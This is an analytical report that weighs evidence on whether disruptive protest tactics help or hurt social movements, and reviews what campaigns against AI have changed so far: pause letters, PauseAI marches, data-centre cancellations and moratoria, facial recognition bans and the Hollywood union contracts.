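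Sympathisers reacted much like everyone else. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research. Liberals reacted similarly to protesters who stopped carloads of Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a rally. Participants tended to see extreme actions as immoral and then identified less with the people who took them. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally expected these tactics to win popular support.

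A larger experiment in France, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, had similar results. A representative sample of 8,001 people either read about one of four protests (a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure) or were in a control group. Those who read about extreme actions were less willing than the control group to join the climate movement and less supportive of the activists and of policies such as a carbon tax, and these differences were larger for more extreme actions.

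It is less certain that people also turn against the activists' cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. The extreme tactics made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for climate action.

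Experiments like these also don't account for differences in how many people hear about each protest. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of the six experiments, Ozden objects that extreme actions usually get far more media coverage, which could make up for a weaker effect on each person who hears about them. Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 2 per cent of them, a gain of 20,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 20 million would gain 40,000 even if it won over only 0.2 per cent.

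The extra coverage from a blockade helps a movement only if the blockade wins over more people than it puts off. If the movement instead loses the support of 0.2 per cent of those who hear about the blockade, the extra coverage turns a small loss into a loss of 40,000 people. The French experiment suggests a loss, because support fell below the level in the control group. But coverage can also make an issue more important to voters without changing their opinion of it, and these experiments weren't designed to measure that.

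### The radical flank effect

Extreme tactics may help other groups in the same movement even if they harm the group that uses them. The radical flank effect is how a movement's radical groups change support for its moderate ones. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with fictional protest groups. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on delivery trucks. They then read about a second group, which was peaceful in both versions. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, had the same design but used climate groups, and the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies'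 property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The table gives the average ratings of the second, moderate group.

| Rating of the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
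| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant but small. Support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, less than the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The radical animal rights group's tactics cut its own support from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as many points as the moderates gained.

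Unlike radical tactics, radical demands made little difference to the moderate climate group, which had similar support whether the other group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year or phase out its main uses over fifteen. In both experiments, radical tactics helped the moderates more when the group using them made modest demands. In the animal rights experiment, the gain was 0.42 points with modest demands and 0.05 with radical ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

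Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. Opponents of a real movement may also try to persuade the public that its radicals and moderates are the same people. The experiments compared a radical first group with a moderate one, so they don't show whether moderates would do better alongside radicals than on their own.

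Later experiments have not consistently found the effect. The French study found no gain for a moderate climate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about two campaigns. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a campaign about sustainable food at a British university (485 participants), but in a campaign against fracking in the United States (455 participants), it lowered support for the radicals instead. Of these topics, only fracking closely resembles the disputes over reactors and crops.

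### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used nationally representative surveys with 1,415 respondents, taken before and after the protests, in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in this result.

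Ostarek and colleagues link the gain to people's growing awareness of Just Stop Oil. But the whole country could hear about the protests, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The annual United Nations climate conference also took place that month, and people who followed climate news more closely might have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth. The study also covers only about two weeks.

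*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's whole three-year campaign to make the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In another survey, only 16 per cent viewed the group favourably.

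Public opinion turned against a ban on new oil and gas licences during the summer of 2023 but had turned back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, and find that Just Stop Oil had no discernible effect on opinion about licences or climate change. Yet the next government, led by Labour, adopted a ban, and the group ended its disruptive protests in 2025, saying it had won. Labour might have adopted the ban anyway. If the protests did contribute, they did so without first persuading the public, perhaps by making politicians take a position on licences.

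*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from German news media. It compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with coverage of the more moderate Fridays for Future. After a month with more coverage of the radicals, articles became more favourable to the moderates, as did comments in left-leaning outlets, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains did not last. People who comment on news articles are an unusual sample of the public.

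Field studies have generally found less backlash than experiments. For example, *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that Germans worried more about climate change after protests, with no significant evidence that confrontational ones backfired. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments record people's first reactions to unfamiliar groups, while the public gradually gets used to real ones. The studies also differ in whether they measure opinions of protesters or concern about the climate, and a driver stuck behind a blockade can dislike the protesters and still worry more about the climate.

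### Rain on the day of a rally

Large rallies tend to take place where many people already agree with the protesters, so a link between turnout and later votes doesn't show that the rally changed anything. To address this, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rain as an instrumental variable in *Do Political Protests Matter?*. They studied the first national rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline. Organisers had chosen the date without knowing what the weather would be.

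The researchers compared 2,758 counties, allowing for how often it usually rained in each at that time of year. The calculation resembles the one for soil and threshing machines. Rain cut attendance by 0.082 per cent of a county's population, about half the average turnout. It also reduced the Republican vote in the November 2010 US House elections by 1.04 per cent of the population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 12 or 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21.

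The figure also depends on crowd counts from three sources that often disagreed. It uses the average count for each rally. With the highest count, rain cut attendance by 0.17 per cent of the population, and the same division gives only about 6 votes. Rain could also have affected votes in other ways. It may have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who came, and it cut local newspaper coverage that week by 20 to 25 per cent. The estimate is therefore best understood as the effect of a successful rally, including its atmosphere and publicity.

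The effects lasted at least eighteen months. In October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher in districts that had stayed dry, compared with an average of 12 per cent. Donations to a Tea Party fund that year were about 14 per cent higher in dry counties. Members of Congress from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a campaign group scored in 2010.

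Signalling does not easily explain this, because rain does not depend on what local people already think. Madestam and colleagues argue instead that the rallies built the movement by bringing together people who later organised and persuaded their neighbours. But the Tea Party's supporters could vote for a major party that wanted their votes, and many opponents of technologies could not. The study also compares larger and smaller peaceful rallies, so it provides no evidence about blockades or sabotage.

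### What experts think

Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, asked 120 academics in 2023 what makes protest movements succeed. The academics considered the strategic use of non-violent disruption the most important factor within a movement's control. They expected disruption to work better for causes that already have public support.

The academics were judging overall success, which can include pressure on companies and governments as well as popularity. This may explain why their view seems to conflict with the experiments. Feinberg and colleagues accept that extreme protest can put pressure on institutions and raise awareness of a movement, which is why they call the choice a dilemma. The academics may also have taken "strategic" disruption to mean only well-planned disruption, in which case they were endorsing something that is hard to identify in advance.

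The academics and the American experiments disagree more directly about popular causes. If disruption works better for these causes, we might expect sympathisers to excuse it, but in the experiments they mostly didn't. The academics could still be right if disruption works by giving politicians a reason to act on a view that voters already hold. But their opinion isn't independent evidence, as a new experiment would be, because it draws on existing research that has concentrated on large and successful movements.

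### Messages about AI

Experiments related to AI have mainly tested messages, not protest tactics. In 2023, work by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, suggested that people become more supportive of a pause in AI development after seeing media coverage of the risk of extinction. This shows that a message can change what people say soon after hearing it, but not whether the change lasts for months or how people would react if the message came from someone blocking the entrance to an AI company.

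No experiment published up to 2026 appears to have compared peaceful and disruptive protests against AI. The studies of other movements may be a reasonable guide to first reactions, because most people know as little about AI protest groups as participants knew about the fictional groups in the studies. The studies are a poorer guide to what would happen after years of publicity.

### From opinion to deployment

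None of these studies measured whether anyone built, bought or used less of a technology. Most recorded opinions within minutes or weeks, and even the Tea Party study followed the protests' effects only as far as elections and votes in Congress. One extra conservative vote per member will change few laws if most bills pass or fail by wide margins.

A gain in public opinion can have a large effect or none, depending on how a country makes its decision. If a gain like the 3.3 points for Friends of the Earth had carried over into votes, it would have been about seven times the shift needed to reverse the result of Austria's referendum on the Zwentendorf reactor. In France, where the major parties agreed on nuclear power, the same gain might have had no effect. Across the eighteen countries Kolb studied, a movement's strength alone did not reliably predict how much of a nuclear programme it prevented.

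Disruption can also change deployment without improving public opinion. The occupiers at Wyhl kept the builders out, an effect that an experiment on attitudes toward them would not have measured. Such an experiment would also miss some of the harm disruption can do to a movement. The British government cited Just Stop Oil's protests to justify stricter laws against protest, which could make later campaigns harder.

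Researchers could in principle use rain to study how protests affect deployment, by comparing how often planned nuclear power stations opened when the first large protest fell on a wet day and when it fell on a dry one. Most countries planned too few reactors for this to work. The method would be more promising for technologies that depend on many local decisions, such as wind farms, fracking wells or data centres, because researchers could compare hundreds of sites under similar laws.

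## What campaigns against AI have changed so far

Some campaigners want companies to stop training more powerful AI models. Others want to keep data centres out of their towns, or to limit what police forces and employers may do with AI. Training is part of development rather than deployment, but a model must be trained before it can be deployed. The table shows where these disputes stood in early December 2026. Several are only a year or two old, so some of the judgements may change.

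| Target | Outcome so far | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most powerful models | Open letters, marches and bills in Congress, but no pause | None known |
| Data centres, local campaigns | Dozens of cancelled projects and hundreds of local pauses | Local reductions and delays, probably with much relocation |
| Data centres, New York State | A pause of up to one year on permits for large sites | Delay |
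| Police use of facial recognition | Bans in some American cities, later loosened in others | Local reductions and changed terms |
| Sales of facial recognition to police | Three large companies stopped or paused sales in 2020 | Little, because police had other suppliers |
| Generative AI in film and television | Limits in union contracts | Changed terms |

### Calls to pause frontier training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) describes them all as AI researchers, but anyone could sign online, and the best-known signatories included businesspeople such as Elon Musk.

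No leading laboratory announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model, and in July Musk launched an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have observed part of the six-month pause. But Altman criticised the letter, and nothing suggests that it changed OpenAI's schedule. Most of the people who signed were asking someone else to stop, unlike the biologists who suspended their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

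The letter may have had more influence on governments. It helped put AI safety in the news, as did the sudden popularity of ChatGPT and public warnings from prominent researchers. Britain held the first international summit on the subject that November, but the summit did not restrict any model.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This was a much larger demand than the institute's 2023 call for a pause of at least six months, because the ban had no fixed end date. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but no company gave up its plans to develop superintelligence.

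PauseAI, the best-known group protesting AI, began in 2023 when Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, started coordinating online with people who wanted an international pause in AI development. Shaastra reports that it has chapters in 15 countries and its volunteers train citizens to lobby politicians. The group accepts many uses of AI but wants to prevent companies from building or deploying highly capable general-purpose systems until people can control them safely.

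In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have offices. A few hundred people took part, far fewer than in the unsuccessful march on the Creys-Malville reactor. No company is known to have changed its plans because of the London march. The organisers may have gained members or press coverage, but these would matter only if a later campaign drew on them.

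### Bills and company promises

Members of Congress have taken up some of the campaigners' demands. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

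None of these bills is law. They are evidence that campaigners have found allies, though the politicians may have reached similar views on their own. Kolb linked conflict among elites to the success of campaigns against nuclear power. That kind of conflict now exists to some degree over AI in the United States, but it has not yet led to a federal restriction on training.

Some American states have changed the rules for AI companies. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law, which advocacy groups helped draft and promote, doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

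In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. Dafoe expects competition to create this pressure, but a company that wants to continue also has a reason to describe its choice that way. Anthropic isn't known to have paused training under the old promise, so the change removed only a possible future restriction.

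### The models withdrawn in June 2026

Campaigners had failed to get finished AI models withdrawn, but the US government did so for nineteen days in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis published in October calls the result a licensing system in practice.

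There is little sign that a campaign contributed to the order. PauseAI and the open letters called for rules that covered every developer and lasted until the technology was safe. The order applied to one company and ended in less than three weeks. Governments use export controls mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals, which was not the campaigners' main concern. But in November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so the lack of documents mentioning campaigners is only weak evidence that they had no influence. Years of public warnings might have made officials quicker to act.

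In an earlier case that is easier to judge, Italy would probably have restricted ChatGPT even without the pause letter. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The timing is consistent with the letter having prompted the order, but the authority had already blocked another chatbot, Replika, in February. It acted under privacy law both times, and ChatGPT returned with new privacy notices and age checks.

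### Data centres that opponents stopped

Companies train and run AI on computers in data centres. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and most need permission from a town or county. Opponents therefore have the kind of local veto that American campaigners used against nuclear reactors. Most object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and many would accept a data centre somewhere else.

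Several organisations count the data centre projects that opposition has disrupted. Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, counts cancellations, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* gives its figures for 2024 and 2025. Data Center Watch, which sells reports on political risk, adds together projects that opponents blocked and projects they only delayed. Its figures for 2025 appear in Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 in its own *Q1 2026* (2026), and those for the second quarter in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports the latest count, which comes from a firm called Relae.

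| Period | Counted by | What it covers | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 6 | – |
| 2025 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
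| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The rows use different definitions, so they don't form a single trend. Fortune reports just over 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the 75 projects disrupted in that quarter were probably only delayed.

Of the sixteen projects in Relae's figures, local governments formally refused seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. When officials refused a permit after protests, the protests probably influenced them, since a council would normally want the tax revenue from a data centre. Some of the developers who withdrew may also have lacked money or a power supply.

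Opponents have affected only a small share of planned data centre construction. In January 2026 activists or residents were contesting 99 of 770 planned American data centres, and about 40 per cent of projects that meet sustained opposition are cancelled, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. If 40 per cent of the 99 were cancelled, that would be about 40 projects, or 5 per cent of those planned. This estimate may be too high because not every dispute lasts, or too low because new ones keep starting. Bisnow also points out that cancellations rose partly because companies proposed more projects.

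Even clear opposition doesn't always work. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but builders started work on it weeks later.

### Local and state moratoria

By October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Most are pauses that give officials time to write standards (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

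Local pauses on new data centres vary in length. The city council of Memphis, Tennessee, split 6–6 on an 18-month pause in October and then passed one of 135 days, while Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its pause to 30 June 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Independence County, Arkansas, has banned data centres through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several other places that acted before any developer applied. Boise, Idaho, also acted before receiving an application, in November.

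A moratorium has no immediate effect where no one has applied to build a data center. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry, checked projects one by one and found that moratoria would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Excluding a pause in Texas, about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with a moratorium, and about 2.3 gigawatts of that was likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come into use in 2027. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site, began after the developer had its permits, or would end before the developer needed them.

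Developers who already hold permits can also sue. One company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, because the county had confirmed that zoning rules allowed it. The company argues that a later moratorium can't take away its right to build, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch both have an interest in their conclusions, since the first sells to investors in the boom and the second sells warnings about it. Their figures can still both be right, because SemiAnalysis asked how much of the capacity expected soon would be late, and a project refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2029. If opposition affects future data centres more than those under way, as it did with West German reactors, the reduction in capacity will not appear in figures for 2027.

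There is currently no sign of a national slowdown in data center construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that the largest American cloud companies are starting more construction than ever. It forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by 2024.

New York is the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. In the summer of 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. The evidence that campaigners influenced this decision is fairly good. Hochul had said that municipalities should decide. Environmental groups rallied at the state capitol in May, and in June the legislature passed a stricter pause that applied from 20 megawatts. Hochul, who faced an election in November, then issued her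 narrower order. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that Food & Water Watch, a national campaign group, had originally proposed a three-year pause.

The order affects a small market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres operating at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. But New York had only four large data centres running, and developers had applied to build 39 more, so the pause could delay a lot of construction.

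Maine nearly became the first state to impose a data center moratorium. Its legislature approved a pause until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

Texas also stopped projects, but its stated reason was grid stability. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, saying officials needed the information to keep the grid stable. He said none could proceed until the audit was finished (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026)). Grid stability was a real problem, but Abbott was also seeking re-election, as E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* notes, so both may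 have influenced his decision.

### Where the data centres went instead

A developer who loses one site can look for another. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that local bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new data centres are going to rural ones. Bans may have pushed projects into the countryside, but developers might have chosen it anyway because land is cheaper and large sites are easier to find there. Counts of cancelled projects record where opponents won, but not whether the developers then built elsewhere.

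A chip shortage makes opposition more likely to move data centres elsewhere than to reduce their number. Suppose a company can buy enough chips to fill ten data centres and has permission to build twelve. If opponents stop two, the company can still fill ten. Opposition would reduce the total only if fewer than ten sites remained. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think chips may become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If so, campaigns will have less effect on the amount of AI computing and more on its location.

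Besides opposition, the main explanation for data centre delays is a shortage of power and grid equipment. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists limited power, scarce grid equipment and opposition among the reasons. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar claim about the United States. Even if the warning was right, we couldn't attribute all those delays to protesters.

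Opponents have probably had their most lasting effect on the conditions under which data centres are built. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro offers faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet a set of standards. The state's House voted 134–68 to write those standards into law, but the Senate did not act, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). One Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. If most local pauses end in standards, as officials say they will, data centres will usually cost more and disturb their neighbours less.

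### Facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. More than a dozen cities followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for these laws, and they had strong evidence. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial systems misjudged the sex of up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

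In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Within days, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its system, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. Campaigners had been pressing Amazon for two years, and it had defended its product throughout, so the protests seem to have determined the timing. But the protests were about policing in general, and without the earlier campaign the companies might not have responded by restricting facial recognition.

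Amazon extended its pause on police use of its facial recognition software indefinitely in 2021. But the police still wanted the technology, unlike the shoppers who objected to genetically modified food, and they could buy it elsewhere. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. The largest companies may have reduced total use somewhat by withdrawing, but they also left more of the market to firms that cared less about their public image.

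The city bans did more, but some did not last. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia required the legislature's approval for local police to use it in 2021, and replaced that rule with detailed conditions a year later. Both places moved from a near-ban to conditional use partly because officials were worried about rising crime. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got round their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches, a very small-scale case of relocation.

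### The Hollywood contracts

American film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and actors joined them in July. Pay was the largest issue, but both unions also wanted limits on generative AI.

The writers' contract, agreed that September, doesn't ban AI, but a studio can't treat AI output as a writer's work to reduce the writer's pay or credit, and can't require a writer to use AI. The studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The actors' contract, agreed in November, requires a studio to get an actor's consent for a digital copy of the actor's face or voice, and to pay the actor for it. Neither contract settled whether studios could train AI on writers' and actors' past work.

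There is little doubt that the writers' strike changed the terms on which studios could use AI. Before the strike, the studios had rejected the writers' AI proposals and offered only annual meetings about the technology, but they accepted limits after the writers had been out for nearly five months. The journalist Brian Merchant, interviewed during the strikes for Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, expected the writers and actors to do better than the Luddites because they had legal, well-organised unions and could force employers to negotiate.

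The writers also struck at a good time. In 2023 no studio could replace them with AI, so they still had labour to withhold, unlike many of the hand workers Hobsbawm described. Workers whose jobs AI can already do would have less bargaining power.

Other workers have since won similar terms. In 2025, video game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires consent for digital copies of their voices and movements. Employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter have won a contract that protects them from being replaced by generative AI, according to Shaastra. Nobody has measured how much less AI these employers use as a result. The contracts cover only the employers that signed them, and a union has to defend the terms whenever a contract ends.

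### Public opinion, votes and laws

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Gallup found in May that nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. In a Bowling Green State University poll that October, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

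When people voted on data centres, they nearly always chose restrictions. Voters decided 47 local measures in 2026 up to 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to Ballotpedia figures that Greenwood cites. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 measures in Ohio, where several towns banned all data centres and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

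Many of these measures reached the ballot because local opponents were already well organised, so the places that voted are not a random sample. Some measures were also only advisory. But several of the Ohio measures won more than 70 per cent of the vote, so they would probably have passed in less hostile towns too.

It is harder to tell whether AI decided any election between candidates. For the first time since 1996, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia, after campaigns about how data centres affect household bills. Several of the governors elected in November had called for a pause on data centre construction. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes these results as a defeat for the industry but warns that a single issue rarely decides a state or national race. Voters were also worried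 about prices and corruption. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently affected the result.

In Texas, Abbott had frozen new connections in August and still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium. Both candidates had something to offer voters who disliked data centres, so it is hard to tell from the result how much the issue mattered.

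Politicians may respond to opposition to AI. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* recounts that several council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats after approving a data centre. Councillors elsewhere could easily conclude that approving one would put their own seats at risk. Meanwhile, a network of political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the 2026 elections but achieved little, according to Ruddock.

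Public opinion has affected local rules and at least one state's policy, but not federal law. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026. Congress has not passed it. A data centre affects particular voters, who can see it and know which councillors approved it, whereas training a new model needs no local permit and doesn't affect a particular group of local voters. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may never have to choose between candidates who disagree about it, and the poll doesn't measure what that person would give up to slow it down.

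## Arguments over whether the historical record applies to AI

### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy and leads to many further inventions, as electricity did. In *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman put AI in this group and argue that such technologies spread by default because they are useful and keep getting cheaper. *Efficacy of AI Activism* recounts their examples of societies that refused technologies but eventually adopted them. The Ottoman Empire had no Turkish-language printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns kept out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, and imperial China turned away British manufactures.

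Harrison's first reply to Suleyman is that even if every technology spreads eventually, people may be able to hold one back for a long time, and that even a short halt to AI could be vital. The Ottoman delay lasted about 270 years, counting from Gutenberg's press. But rulers ordered these refusals, so they provide little evidence about the effects of protest. Each also kept a technology out of only one country while others went on using it. That would be enough for someone who wants to stop their own police from using facial recognition, but not for someone who fears that a company anywhere could lose control of an AI system.

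Suleyman is less fatalistic than this argument suggests. *The Coming Wave* claims that the option of "perhaps even just slowing down or taking a different path isn't there", but Bhaskar and Suleyman also propose a ten-part plan for containing technology, which includes social movements, treaties and the use of choke points to buy time. If choke points can buy time, people can slow AI down. In *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit or even close down a technology at any stage.

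The effect of a short pause depends on its timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Harrison's second reply is that who develops a technology, and why, matters more than how general it is. He contrasts individual tinkerers such as Benjamin Franklin with the few large corporations that build the most advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. But large companies also built the electricity grids, so he is comparing the inventors of one technology with the companies deploying another. Campaigners can put pressure on a few corporations more easily than on thousands of tinkerers, although the corporations have more money and stronger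 reasons to resist.

Genetic engineering is better evidence against Suleyman. It has uses in medicine, industry and farming, but it spread through medicine while European farmers grew hardly any modified crops. So a movement can keep a general technology out of one important use.

### Railways and strategic weapons

Mikhail Samin, replying to Harrison's essay, objected that none of the restrained technologies had companies as rich as AI's behind it or mattered as much to national competitiveness. He thought AI was "more like railroads". He pointed out that technology lobbying in the United States alone came to $957 million in 2023, though only part of it concerned AI. Harrison answered that other industries also had a great deal to lose. Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, and the government reversed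 it the next year.

Harrison admitted that he didn't know how profitable or strategically important railways had been. In 1825 landowners and canal companies helped defeat the bill for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester. The company then chose a new route that avoided some hostile estates, and Parliament approved it in 1826. If AI is like railways, we would expect opponents to change where companies build and on what terms, but not to greatly reduce how much they build. So far this is roughly what has happened with data centres.

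Some countries have shown restraint despite national competition. Sweden worked towards nuclear weapons from the 1940s and could make them by the late 1950s, but formally gave up the effort in 1968. *Efficacy of AI Activism* lists several reasons. A small arsenal would have deterred little and might have drawn Sweden into a war, the money was needed for the welfare state, and going ahead could have split the governing Social Democrats. Campaigners strengthened the opposition within the party and among the public. Kazakhstan's president suggested in 1992 that his country should temporarily remain a nuclear state, but it had given up its inherited weapons by 1995.

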